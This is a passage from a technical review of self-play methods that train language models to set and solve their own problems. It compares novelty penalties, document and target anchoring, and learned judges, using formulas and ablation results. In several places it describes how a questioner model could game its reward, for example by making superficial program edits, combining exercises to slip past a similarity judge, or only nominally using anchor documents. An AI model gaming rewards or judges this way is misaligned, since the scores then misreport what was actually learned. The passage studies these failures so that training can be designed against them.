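R-Diverse has both terms, and both compare the embedded solution programs described earlier. Within a batch, Li, He and colleagues keep R-Zero's cluster penalty, but they form the clusters from these embeddings instead of from shared words. They also compare each new question with a memory of earlier questions that passed the agreement filter:

history penalty = ½ × max(0, nearest − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, mean − 0.25)

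"Nearest" is the similarity to the closest program in the memory, and "mean" is the average similarity to all the programs there. The full reward is the difficulty reward minus both penalties.

A new question with a nearest similarity of 0.9 and a mean similarity of 0.45 would receive a history penalty of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A less familiar question, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.35, would receive a penalty of only 0.1. The nearest-match term discourages close copies of any past question. The mean term discourages questions from areas that fill much of the memory, so it can still penalize common families more than rare ones after every family has appeared at least once.

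The thresholds mean that a repeated question can still earn a reward. An exact copy of an isolated past question, with a mean similarity below 0.25, has a history penalty of 0.25. If it still splits the solver's answers evenly, it earns 0.25 before the batch penalty. Repeating the question may be useful if the solver has not yet mastered it.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse reached an average of 52.59 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero. Li, He and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

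| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.59 |
| Without the nearest-match term | 50.60 |
| Without the mean term | 50.64 |
| Without either history term | 49.88 |
| Without translation into programs | 50.79 |
| Without programs or embeddings | 50.50 |

Each history term alone added a little over 0.7 points, while the two together added 2.7, which fits the explanation that they catch different kinds of repetition. The memory also seems to have mattered more than the use of programs, since removing it lowered the score more. But the experiments seem to use one run of each version, so small differences between versions are not reliable. Li, Huang and colleagues found a much smaller advantage over R-Zero when they re-implemented the method.

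The coding model has 7 billion parameters, more than the 4-billion-parameter solver, and the model that embeds its programs has another 1.5 billion. Li, Huang and colleagues object that using these extra models departs from the aim of a model that produces its own training feedback. Even with them, a training round took about six hours, compared with 7.5 for R-Zero. But Li, He and colleagues also improved how the questioner's training shares computing time, so these figures don't isolate how much time the program comparison adds.

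A questioner can make superficial changes to programs just as it can to words. For example, it could take a question that asks for the remainder when a sequence's 2,026th term is divided by 7, and ask for the square of that remainder, written backwards. The program becomes longer and may move away from its neighbours, but the difficult part for the solver stays the same. The questioner could also learn phrases that lead the coding model to write a loop for one version of an exercise and a formula for another.

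Subtracting a penalty also lets novelty make up for a low difficulty reward. Suppose one question is unlike anything in the memory but so easy that the solver gives the same answer every time. Its reward is 0, while a familiar question with a difficulty reward of 0.3 and total penalties of 0.4 earns −0.1. GRPO compares the two rewards, so it trains the questioner to write more questions like the easy one, even though R-Diverse's filter will keep that question from reaching the solver.

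### Asking a model whether two questions match

R-Quest uses a language model to compare questions directly. The judge is a frozen copy of the model that the questioner and solver started from, so the method doesn't need a stronger outside model. Li, Huang and colleagues give the judge two questions and ask for a brief comparison, then a verdict of "same type" or "different". Their instructions define a type much as the audit defined a problem family.

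Each question in a batch goes through this comparison with *K* others, chosen at random, and *K* is normally 8. One match is enough to reject it. The reward for a question that passes the separate validity check is

reward = difficulty reward if there are no matches, and 0 otherwise

If a share *p* of the other questions would count as matches, the chance of passing is approximately

(1 − *p*)ᴷ

The exact chance is slightly different because the method never picks the same comparison question twice. If *m* of the other *B* − 1 questions match, the chance that none of the *K* comparison questions match is the number of ways to choose *K* questions from the *B* − 1 − *m* that don't match, divided by the number of ways to choose *K* from all *B* − 1. With 2,048 questions in a batch, the approximation is very close.

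With *K* = 8, a question from a family with a 5% share passes about 66% of the time. At shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, the chance falls to about 43%, 17% and 6%. A family's average reward is its difficulty reward multiplied by this chance, so it falls quickly as the family's share grows. In the ten-family example, the best family would settle at about 11%. Even if its difficulty reward were 0.50 and the other nine families' were only 0.25, it would settle at 17%. In that case, R-Zero's penalty would let it reach 32.5%, even if the clusters matched the families perfectly.

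Comparing every pair in the batch would take about 2.1 million judgments. Eight comparisons per question take at most 16,384, though the judge must write a short analysis for each.

In round five, the five largest families made up 24.0% of the solver's training questions in R-Quest, compared with 69.0% in R-Zero. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted both sets in the same way and did not enforce novelty during training, so this is stronger evidence than a score from the training judge would be. But R-Quest also filters out invalid questions, which could change the mix of families. When *K* was varied, a stricter novelty check reduced the concentration further, which is the evidence that the check itself matters.

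The check had a smaller effect on the solver's best score. Without it, R-Quest's highest mathematics average over five rounds was 51.02, compared with 51.64 for the full method. Its averages were also 0.71 points lower on two code benchmarks and 0.95 points lower on three general reasoning benchmarks.

The judge can wrongly pass repeated questions or wrongly fail new ones. If a family has a 30% share and varied wording makes the judge miss half the matches, the chance that a question from that family passes rises from 6% to about 27%. If the judge wrongly reports a match in 5% of comparisons between different exercises, a completely new question fails about a third of the time, because it has to get through eight comparisons.

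The judge's instructions are to answer "different" unless the common pattern is clear and specific. A questioner could exploit this by combining two familiar exercises, such as asking for the number of divisors of a term in a "multiply, then add" sequence. Some combinations teach the solver something useful, but others only add an easy step that makes the familiar part harder for the judge to recognise.

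R-Quest also lacks R-Diverse's memory of earlier rounds. If a batch contained twenty equally common families, the top five would make up 25% of it, close to the 24.0% in round five. Each question would pass the novelty check about two times in three, and the questioner could reuse the same twenty families in the next round with no additional penalty. The next batch would look just as varied, even if nothing in it was new to the solver.

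## Tying questions to material outside the loop

A novelty reward reduces the reward for repetition, but the questioner still has to come up with new kinds of question by itself. Anchoring adds outside material to the questioner's prompt, such as a web page, a problem written by a person, or a theorem that the solver can't yet prove. This material changes from one prompt to the next, so the questions should change too, whereas R-Zero's questioner gets the same prompt every time.

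Changing the prompt alters the argument that maximising reward leads to a single problem family. Suppose each prompt contains a document *d*, drawn at random with probability *P*(*d*). Let *p*(*i* | *d*) be the share of questions written from that document that belong to family *i*, and let *r*(*i*, *d*) be their average reward. Summing over documents and then over families gives

expected reward = Σ *P*(*d*) Σ *p*(*i* | *d*) *r*(*i*, *d*)

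For any one document, the reward is still linear, so the questioner still gets the most reward by writing from a single family. But training can't change how often each document appears. If one family brings the most reward for a page about tides and another for a page about bond prices, a questioner that maximises its reward writes from both families.

Tying questions to documents prevents collapse only if the problem type with the highest reward depends on the document. Suppose a "multiply, then add" sequence problem gets a reward of 0.50 whatever the document is about, while questions that really use the document get 0.45. The questioner then maximizes its reward by ignoring the document, or by borrowing a name from it for another sequence problem. An anchoring method therefore needs a way to lower the reward for questions that don't really use the document, and not all methods have one.

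### Documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases its questions on 20,000 web documents covering mathematics and general subjects. The same model acts as questioner and solver. The questioner reads a passage and writes a question whose answer it takes from the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The questioner can make up to 1,024 attempts at each passage, but only one valid question per passage is used to train the solver, so a passage that is easy to write about can't supply more training questions than any other.

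The questioner's reward depends on the pass rate *p*, measured over eight answers:

reward = exp(−(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

This reward peaks at 1 when *p* is 0.5, like R-Zero's, but falls more slowly at first as *p* moves away from 0.5. At a pass rate of 0.25 it is 82% of its maximum, compared with 50% for R-Zero's reward at the same agreement rate. A question that the system can't parse earns −0.1. The questioner is instructed to use the passage, but the reward includes no check that it does.

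In one of the paper's examples, the same passage leads to harder questions later in training. The passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the questioner generates a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later question describes a hypothetical planet whose moon is as wide as ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The task is to find the distance to the star. The calculation gives about 149.7 million km, and the closest answer option is 149.6 million km, the passage's figure for the distance to the Sun.

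Training Qwen3-4B-Base this way raised its average on eleven benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero. In a separate comparison, Liu, Jin and colleagues' system scored 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them. When they used R-Zero's difficulty reward in the document-based system, it scored 43.6. Most of the lead over R-Zero therefore doesn't come from the shape of the reward, though the two systems also differ in their answer keys.

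DARC, the method that Fan and colleagues propose as a cure for R-Zero's shifting target, adds a check that questions use their documents. It trains the questioner first and the solver afterwards. In the first stage, the questioner receives a document and a target pass rate τ of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, for an easy, medium or hard question. A judge model decides whether the question is grounded in the document. The reward is

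reward = 1 − |pass rate − τ| if the question is grounded, and −1 otherwise

The pass rate comes from a fixed solver that can't see the document, and the answer key is the majority answer of a solver that can. Suppose the target pass rate is 0.2 and the fixed solver gets two of its eight answers right. The question gets a reward of 0.95 if it is grounded in the document and −1 if it isn't, so a sequence problem that only borrows a name from the document should score worse than a grounded question, however well it matches the target. Asking for three levels of difficulty also keeps the questioner from aiming every question at the same pass rate.

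In the second stage, the questioner is frozen and writes up to 60,000 questions, a third at each difficulty level. The solver trains on them from easy to hard. To produce the pseudo-labels, the same model answers each question eight times with access to the document, and the majority answer becomes the label. Questions with less than 30% agreement are dropped. Since the questioner has stopped learning, any variety has to come from the documents.

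Fan and colleagues report an average gain of 10.9 points over nine benchmarks and three starting models. The gains on the individual models range from 6.4 to 16.0, and the weakest model gained the most:

| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE, re-run | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

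The SPICE column comes from a re-run with DARC's documents and prompts. Liu, Jin and colleagues' published scores on the same nine benchmarks average 51.4 and 55.4 for the two Qwen models. Using those scores instead would cut DARC's lead to less than a point on each model.

Documents also contain things worth learning, so better scores don't prove that they helped by making the questions more varied. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same collection by ordinary next-word prediction, without any questions. Its mathematics average rose from 53.1 to 62.9, a gain of 9.8 points, compared with 13.6 for DARC. On the 8-billion-parameter model, next-word prediction gained only 2.2 points, compared with 7.8 for DARC. DARC's solver never reads the documents, but it trains on questions and answers drawn from them, so it still receives some of their content.

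Training the questioner helped only modestly. When the researchers replaced the trained questioner with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, the solver's averages fell by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning. Using pseudo-labels from a solver without the document lowered the averages by 1.7 and 0.5 points, respectively. Having the document did not always improve answers. On questions where it changed the result, Qwen3-4B-Base did better with the document 50.9% of the time overall, but only 39.2% of the time when the document was longer than about 5,000 tokens.

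Neither set of results includes a count of problem families. Solver scores and the reasoning about changing prompts are the only support for the claim that using documents prevents questioner collapse, so an audit like the one of R-Zero's questions would be very useful.

### Human examples

A few problems written by people can serve the same purpose as a document. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds such examples to R-Zero. Each time the questioner generates a problem, it receives between zero and five examples drawn at random from a pool. The pool is a 1% or 5% sample (about 2,300 or 11,600 problems) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 problems mined from the web. With zero examples, the questioner generates problems without guidance, as in R-Zero.

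The solver also trains on the human problems. The system ranks human and generated problems by the solver's success on them and keeps those in the middle. It gives the human problems extra weight to keep the solver from forgetting them.

| Starting model | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | Trained on all of WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

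These are averages over the same nine benchmarks as DARC's. With the larger model, a twentieth of the human data did about as well as all of it. However, Yu and colleagues did not try giving the examples to only the questioner or only the solver. A solver that practises on thousands of extra human problems might improve even if the questioner's output stayed just as narrow.

The R-Few paper tracks the variety of the questioner's output with a score based on the different two-word sequences in its questions. In the paper's run of R-Zero, this score fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It later rose as the questions got much longer, and the paper attributes the rise to the extra words. R-Few's score and question length both stayed steady. However, the score only measures wording, so R-Few may still have been repeating the same problems in different words.

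One objection to human examples is that the questioner will inherit their topics. If it sees three problems about mortgages, it will probably write another one about mortgages. Yu and colleagues have evidence that the topics also affect what the solver learns. They trained separate systems, each with WebInstruct problems from a single subject, and tested them on the subjects in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Problems from a subject tended to help most with that same subject. Mathematics problems were the most widely useful, and the links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics were strong.

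They see this as an advantage because a developer can steer the system by choosing the examples. That is fair if the developer knows which subjects the solver needs, but steering helps less if the aim is to find useful problems that nobody thought to include. The prompts with no examples leave some room for such problems. These prompts make up a sixth of the total if the number of examples is equally likely to be anything from zero to five. But they are the same as R-Zero's prompts, and nothing keeps their questions from narrowing as R-Zero's do.

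R-Few also uses R-Zero's reward, including the penalty on shared wording. The paper describes an added term that rewards questions for staying close in meaning to the human examples, but neither its reward formula nor its algorithm includes this term. So the reward doesn't directly encourage the questioner to use the examples, which influence it only through its tendency to continue the pattern in its prompt. Adding the term would fix this, but it would also tie the questions more firmly to the examples' topics.

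### Problems the solver can't solve

Documents and examples make the questions more varied without making them useful for a particular goal. If the goal is to solve certain hard problems, the questions can be tied to those problems. The questioner then writes easier problems that might lead up to the hard ones.

Theorem proving was an early application of this idea, though the first version used problems that the solver had already mastered. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) describe the Self-Play Theorem Prover, in which one model both states new theorems and proves them. The system creates theorems by varying known results, much as mathematicians often create new exercises. The questioner trains on its own earlier theorems that the current solver could barely prove. The solver trains on its own correct proofs, a method called expert iteration. In Lean, the system proved 28.5% of the statements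 in the LeanWorkbook collection, compared with a previous best of 13.1% for expert iteration alone.

As Bailey and colleagues describe it, the Self-Play Theorem Prover conditions each new theorem on a solved one. Varied starting theorems seem not to have been enough to keep the output varied. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes a system for generating Lean theorems, lists mode collapse among the Self-Play Theorem Prover's problems, with new theorems settling on specific topics even when the starting ones are diverse. It gives no figures, but if the report is right, the question generator drifted away from the theorems meant to anchor it.

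Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, use unsolved programming problems as anchors. They started with 601 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding-contest problems, and looked for those that ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't solve. They kept 146 as "goalposts". The model had failed each of these in all 100 attempts, at every saved stage of three training runs, and each had also passed two further filters.

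The questioner approaches each goalpost in two steps. It first reads the goalpost and writes an easier version, called the lemma, which must have a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7. It then reads only the lemma and writes a harder version, called the lift, with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.5. Hiding the goalpost during the second step is meant to stop the questioner from copying its surface details. The rewards are

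lemma reward = [4*p*(1 − *p*)]⁵

lift reward = 10*p*((1 − *p*)/0.9)⁹

and −0.5 outside the permitted range. The lemma reward peaks at a pass rate of 0.5 and the lift reward at 0.1. In one example, the goalpost asks how far a man in iron armour can walk on a grid where nearby magnets stop him. The lemma asks for the largest connected group of open squares in a maze, and the lift allows diagonal connections.

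GASP also rejects a new problem if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.95 to any problem already accepted. Without this filter, the problems in some runs became much less varied, even though every lemma still started from a real goalpost. The average score fell only slightly, but the spread between runs grew about fivefold. This is the most direct evidence that anchors alone don't prevent questioner collapse, because a questioner can turn many different contest problems into the same easy exercise.

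With the filter, the trained model solved 33.7% of test problems at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero, which uses no goalposts, and 33.1% for reinforcement learning on the real problems. These gaps are small, and Jana and colleagues used the test problems to pick the best stage of each of their own runs. They had only the one published Absolute Zero model, which its developers had chosen on a wider set of benchmarks.

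GASP also solved 11 of the 146 goalposts in at least one of three runs, while the baselines solved none. The baselines' zero is partly due to selection, because problems were chosen as goalposts only if the baselines failed to solve them. GASP often failed to solve a goalpost that it had solved at the previous stage of training. Still, a version that skipped the lemma and went straight to hard problems solved only two, which suggests that the easier step helped.

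Jana and colleagues point out that they never check whether a lemma or lift leads toward its goalpost. They found that the questioner often kept the story of the original problem but lost the underlying idea, or made a problem harder only by adding conditions. They suggest adding a judge, since models can often recognise a good stepping stone more reliably than they can write one.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

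Bailey and colleagues use such a judge, the Guide, in their theorem-proving system. Their targets are 3,323 Lean theorems, most of them translated automatically from written mathematics problems. They first removed theorems that existing provers found easy, along with many that were false or that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove. The questioner, the solver and the Guide all start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter prover. Each round has four steps:

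1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the questioner reads the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide compares each new theorem with its target and gives it a score.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts, and the questioner trains on its rewards.

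The questioner's reward is a product:

reward = solve-rate score × Guide score

The solve-rate score is 1 minus the pass rate. It drops to 0 if every attempt fails, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates how relevant the theorem is to its target (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4), and whether it has unnecessary premises (0 or 1). Then

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

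with a minimum of 0, and a score of 0 for any conclusion with a complexity of 3 or 4.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts. If the Guide gives it 4 for relevance and finds its conclusion simple with nothing redundant, the Guide score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A harder theorem, proved only once in eight attempts, has a higher solve-rate score of 0.875. But if it is unrelated to its target and has a slightly more complex conclusion, its Guide score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and its reward is about 2.6. The relevance rating rewards the questioner for using its anchor, much as DARC's grounding check does.

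The researchers ran the system for over 200 rounds, far longer than most self-play experiments, and counted the targets that the solver had proved at least once. They also fitted an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate where each method would level off:

| Version | Reads an unsolved target | Guide | Questioner trains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Levels off at 67.1% |
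| Without the Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Levels off at 65.5% |
| Frozen questioner | Yes | No | No | Below both, but above plain reinforcement learning |
| Without targets | No | No | Yes | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

The 1.6-point gap between the first two versions is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the estimated ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The actual counts are stronger evidence that the Guide helps, because the full system was ahead at every point in training. Without the Guide, the questioner came to write long statements joined by "or", so keeping the targets in its prompt was not enough to maintain the quality of its theorems.

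The version without targets also has no Guide, because there are no targets to judge relevance against, so it should be compared with the second row of the table, not the first. Its questioner had a fixed instruction, much like R-Zero's, to pick an area of mathematics at random and state an interesting theorem. It produced plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but training on them did not improve results on the targets. The ceiling for the full system is 7% above that for plain reinforcement learning. Removing the Guide reduces that gain by only 1.6 points, so showing the questioner the targets seems to account for most of it.

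The frozen questioner was also given the targets, but once its theorems became too easy for the solver, the method reverted to reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Bailey and colleagues note that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses a fixed model to generate its practice problems. Tying questions to outside material can keep their subjects varied, but the questioner still has to be trained if its problems are to get harder.

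Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved after about four million attempts across all the theorems. The full system eventually proved nearly 10% of these. When the researchers ran the Self-Play Theorem Prover on the same targets, the full system overtook it after about a million attempts. By round 200, the full system's 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter prover from the same family did with four attempts at each. The smaller model had by then tried each target about 1,600 times, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of long training than for the relative skill of the two models.

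Some evidence suggests that the new theorems worked as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets the solver proved, the share of rounds with a usable practice theorem rose as the proof approached. But that share would also rise if the solver were getting better at that kind of mathematics for other reasons. A stricter test would pair each target with practice theorems written for a different target.

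### Rewarding measured progress

A difficulty reward and a judge's score are both indirect measures of what the solver learns. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure this learning directly. Their system, SOAR, rewards the questioner when practice on its problems makes the solver better at real ones. The questioner never sees the real problems, so they influence it only through the reward.

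The real problems are mathematics questions that the starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, failed 128 times out of 128. SOAR trains on them with one loop inside another. In the outer loop, the questioner writes several sets of 64 problems, with answers. In the inner loop, a copy of the solver trains on one of these sets for ten steps and then attempts 64 of the real problems. The set's reward is

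reward = accuracy after practice − accuracy before practice

averaged over several copies of the solver that train on the same set. The questioner then updates, and the solver goes back to where it was. If the average reward over the last three steps is above 0.01, the solver trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, and the questioner has to improve on that.

Scoring a whole set at once, instead of each question separately as R-Zero does, removes one of the causes of questioner collapse. The solver probably learns less from a set with fifty "multiply, then add" problems than from a mixed set, so the repetitive set would get a lower reward. But all 64 problems in a set get the same reward, which gives the questioner little information about which ones helped.

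The procedure takes a lot of compute. If the questioner writes four question sets and four copies of the solver train on each, a single questioner update requires 16 training runs, or 160 solver updates. The 200 questioner updates that the researchers allowed would require 32,000 solver updates. A difficulty reward needs only some sampled answers. The signal is also weak. One more correct answer out of 64 adds about 0.016, which is more than the threshold for moving the solver forward. Jana and colleagues also criticize the reward because it can be sparse or noisy when the real problems are extremely hard.

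Sundaram and colleagues compared this with a questioner that they trained by the same procedure but rewarded for medium difficulty. They measured variety with the Vendi score on sets of 128 questions, using text embeddings:

| Questioner | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.9 |
| Rewarded for progress on HARP problems | 34.7 |
| Rewarded for progress on MATH problems | 32.0 |
| Rewarded for difficulty | 10.8 |

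MATH and HARP are both collections of competition problems. The difficulty reward cut the score by more than two-thirds, while the progress reward barely changed it. All four rows use the same model and measure, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons of how different rewards affect variety. However, it covers only three questioners trained on difficulty, and a score based on text embeddings can miss when a problem is repeated in different words.

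The solver results also support this. A solver trained only on the hard MATH problems solved 9.6% of similar unseen ones in 32 attempts. Adding the problems from SOAR's successful sets raised this by 9.3 points. Using more computing on the hard problems instead, by giving the first solver four times as many attempts per problem in training, raised it by only 2.8 points. Questions from the difficulty-trained questioners helped less on average and much less reliably. Problems from one of the three questioners gave solvers little or no progress on any benchmark.

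SOAR's problems were better practice, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 32.8% of them to have a fully correct solution, compared with 55% of those from the difficulty-trained questioners. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the difficulty-trained questioners' problems did worse because they lacked variety. That is plausible for a solver that starts out getting nothing right and also trains on real problems with correct answers. Extending the explanation to R-Zero would be risky, because wrong pseudo-labels build up there over many rounds and the solver doesn't train on real problems that could offset them.

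### What anchoring gives up

R-Zero is appealing largely because it needs only a starting model and no data. Every method in this section gives up some of that advantage. SPICE and DARC need a collection of documents, though no questions or answers, and Fan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Self-Guided Self-Play needs theorem statements but not their proofs. R-Few and SOAR need problems with known answers, and GASP needs programming problems with tests. Some of the methods also depend on other models. For example, the Guide put its scores in the required format only 54.7% of the time until the researchers trained it on 2,048 examples made with GPT-4.1 mini.

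Needing outside material is a minor drawback for most purposes, since documents are plentiful and anyone who wants a model to solve certain problems presumably has those problems already. It matters more if self-play is meant to go beyond what people have written. A questioner that starts from human documents can write new problems, but people have chosen their topics.

The subject of the documents affects what the solver learns, as the subject of R-Few's examples did. Liu, Jin and colleagues tried each half of their document collection separately. With only mathematical documents, the solver averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0. With both, it averaged 50.6 and 35.0, which was the best overall average but not the best score in either subject. Topics missing from the collection would probably be missing from the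 practice problems too, and a questioner tied to its documents has little incentive to add them.

Target problems deliberately narrow the choice further, and they also run out. Self-Guided Self-Play writes nothing for a target once the solver has proved it, so the set of targets shrinks as training succeeds, and those that remain may resemble each other. Jana and colleagues leave open how to replace targets that the solver has reached. People could supply more, but if the questioner chose the replacements itself, it could settle on a few kinds of target, just as R-Zero's questioner settles on a few kinds of problem.

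## How much the narrowing costs the solver

A solver that trains on a few repeated problem families could get worse because of the repetition or because of something else that goes wrong in the same rounds. One way to tell is to remove one protection at a time over a long run, as Li, Huang and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B-Base over ten rounds. They compared R-Zero, R-Quest, and two versions of R-Quest, one without the novelty check and one without the validity gate. The untrained model averaged 46.17 on their seven mathematics benchmarks.

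R-Zero's solver peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, 11.57 points below the untrained model. R-Quest's solver scored above 49.10 in every round and ended at 51.92, its best result. Without the novelty check, the solver declined slightly but stayed above the untrained model. Without the validity gate, it did better than R-Zero at first but collapsed in the late rounds.

These runs suggest that flawed questions cause most of the collapse and that repetition does much less harm. R-Quest's reward formula doesn't penalize shared wording, so the version without the novelty check may have had no direct protection against repetition. However, Li, Huang and colleagues did not report how concentrated that version's questions became. At least about 60% of the questions in R-Zero's largest families were flawed, so a gate that rejects flawed questions could also have kept those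 families small.

R-Quest maintains its validity gate by replaying examples that include valid questions with reference answers from GPT-5.6-Sol. This steady supply of correct answers could slow a solver's decline even if the new questions were no better.

The differences are much smaller when each version is judged by its best average in the first five rounds:

| Version | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning |
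|---|---|---|---|
| Validity gate and novelty check | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |
| Validity gate only | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 |
| Novelty check only | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |

In mathematics, the novelty check adds 1.17 points to R-Zero alone but only 0.62 when the validity gate is already in place. The opposite happens in general reasoning, where the check adds 0.32 points alone and 0.95 with the gate. Repetition could do more harm when the repeated questions are flawed, because the solver then practises the same mistake many times, but this would explain only the mathematics result. The experiments seem to use one run of each version, so neither pattern is reliable.

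### When less repetition lowers the score

Reducing repetition does not always help the solver. R-Quest's novelty check normally compares each question with *K* = 8 others from its batch. Li, Huang and colleagues made the check stricter by raising *K* to 16. For a question from a family with a 20% share, this cuts the chance of passing from 16.8% to 2.8%. In round four, the five largest families made up 16.8% of the solver's training questions, down from 30.0%. But the solver scored lower than with *K* = 8 in every round they compared.

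Their explanation is that the stricter check suppressed harder variants that the solver could have learned from. Questions in one family can require quite different reasoning. If a sequence problem asks for the remainder when the tenth term is divided by 7, the solver can work out all ten terms. If it asks for the 2,026th term instead, the solver has to notice that the remainders repeat in a cycle. If the divisor is also changed to 77, the solver can find the cycles for 7 and 11 separately and combine them. The audit would put all three problems in one family because only the constants differ, but the solver can learn something new from each.

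A stricter check leads the questioner to write fewer questions from each large family, which leaves fewer chances for a harder version to appear. At the round-four shares, a sample of 200 would contain an average of about seven questions from each of the five largest families with *K* = 16, compared with twelve with *K* = 8.

Mistakes by the judge could also explain the lower scores. If 5% of comparisons between different exercises produce a false match, doubling the comparisons raises the chance that a new question is wrongly rejected as a repeat from about 34% to 56%. The questioner would often get no reward for a good new question. Scoring the same questions with a more accurate judge would help distinguish this explanation from the loss of harder variants.

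### Why the reported gains differ

Li, He and colleagues reported a much larger benefit from reducing repetition. R-Diverse led R-Zero by 3.52 points in their experiments, but by only 0.72 points when Li, Huang and colleagues re-ran the comparison.

The table compares several methods that aim at variety, all on Qwen3-4B-Base. The Prism row uses averages calculated from its seven separate benchmark scores.

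| Comparison | Untrained | R-Zero | Method | Lead over R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse, five rounds against three | 42.58 | 49.07 | 52.59 | 3.52 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds each | 42.58 | 49.07 | 50.68 | 1.61 |
| R-Diverse, re-run | 46.17 | 49.10 | 49.82 | 0.72 |
| OCNR, re-run | 46.17 | 49.10 | 49.57 | 0.47 |
| R-Quest's novelty check only | 46.17 | 49.10 | 50.27 | 1.17 |
| Prism | 40.34 | 49.93 | 52.52 | 2.59 |

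More than half of R-Diverse's original lead came from its two extra rounds. Counting them is reasonable, since R-Zero got worse after round three and R-Diverse did not, but the gain from those rounds measures how long a method keeps improving rather than how much better it is after the same training. The difference in training may be larger for Prism. Mishra's R-Zero scores match Huang and colleagues' main results on all seven benchmarks. If Mishra took the scores from those results, they come from a solver trained for 45 steps, whereas Prism's solver trained for 80.

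The untrained model's scores also differ between papers, even though its weights are the same. On Minerva Math, it scored 38.24 in Li, He and colleagues' tests and 51.84 in Li, Huang and colleagues'. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it scored 72.60 in Mishra's tests and about 88 in the other two papers. The teams probably used different prompts or extracted and judged the answers differently. These choices greatly change how much self-play appears to help. R-Zero's final scores in the R-Diverse and R-Quest papers are only 0.03 points apart, but its gain over the untrained model is 6.49 points in one and 2.93 in the other.

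Li, Huang and colleagues chose each method's best round by its benchmark average, which favours methods whose scores stay level. If a solver's true average stayed the same for five rounds and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of the five scores would overstate the true average by about 0.6 points. A method that rises to a single peak and then falls benefits less.

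Small tests add more noise. AIME, an American competition, has only 30 problems a year, so five points on one year's test is one and a half problems. A change that size moves the seven-benchmark average by 0.7 points, about equal to R-Diverse's lead in the re-run. Huang and colleagues give R-Zero's average as 49.93 in one table and 49.07 in another. Li, He and colleagues report the scores behind the lower average, which differ from those behind the higher one only on the two AIME tests.

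A change that isn't aimed at variety can also produce a lead of about a point. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images using Python tools. Their questioner's reward is the solver's accuracy with the tools minus its accuracy without them. After three rounds, their two solvers averaged 43.7 and 52.0 on seven visual benchmarks, compared with 42.2 and 51.4 when the questioner had R-Zero's difficulty reward.

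In the re-runs on a second model, OctoThinker-3B, novelty rewards alone gave almost no benefit. R-Zero averaged 28.25, OCNR 28.12 and R-Diverse 28.61. R-Quest, which also has the validity gate, reached 30.69.

The choice of round matters more than any of these details. In Li, He and colleagues' experiments, R-Zero had fallen to 42.9 by round five, so R-Diverse led by nearly ten points in that round. In the ten-round runs, R-Quest led R-Zero by 17.32 points in the final round, but it led R-Zero's best round by only 2.82. Stopping R-Zero at its peak avoids most of the loss, although finding the peak requires test problems with known answers.

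### Separating variety from other changes

Each of these methods changes several things at once, so experiments that remove one part are more informative than comparisons of whole systems. In the simplest such experiment, Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's repetition penalty, which lowered the mathematics average from 49.07 to 45.76 and the general reasoning average from 31.15 to 28.73. A crude penalty on shared wording therefore seems to help more than most of the later refinements. Huang and colleagues conclude that varied questions are crucial, but they did not measure how much more repetitive the questions became without the penalty.

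R-Diverse both penalizes questions that resemble old ones and replays old questions to the solver, but only the penalty encourages the questioner to write something different. Li, He and colleagues' results separate the two:

| | Without replay | With replay |
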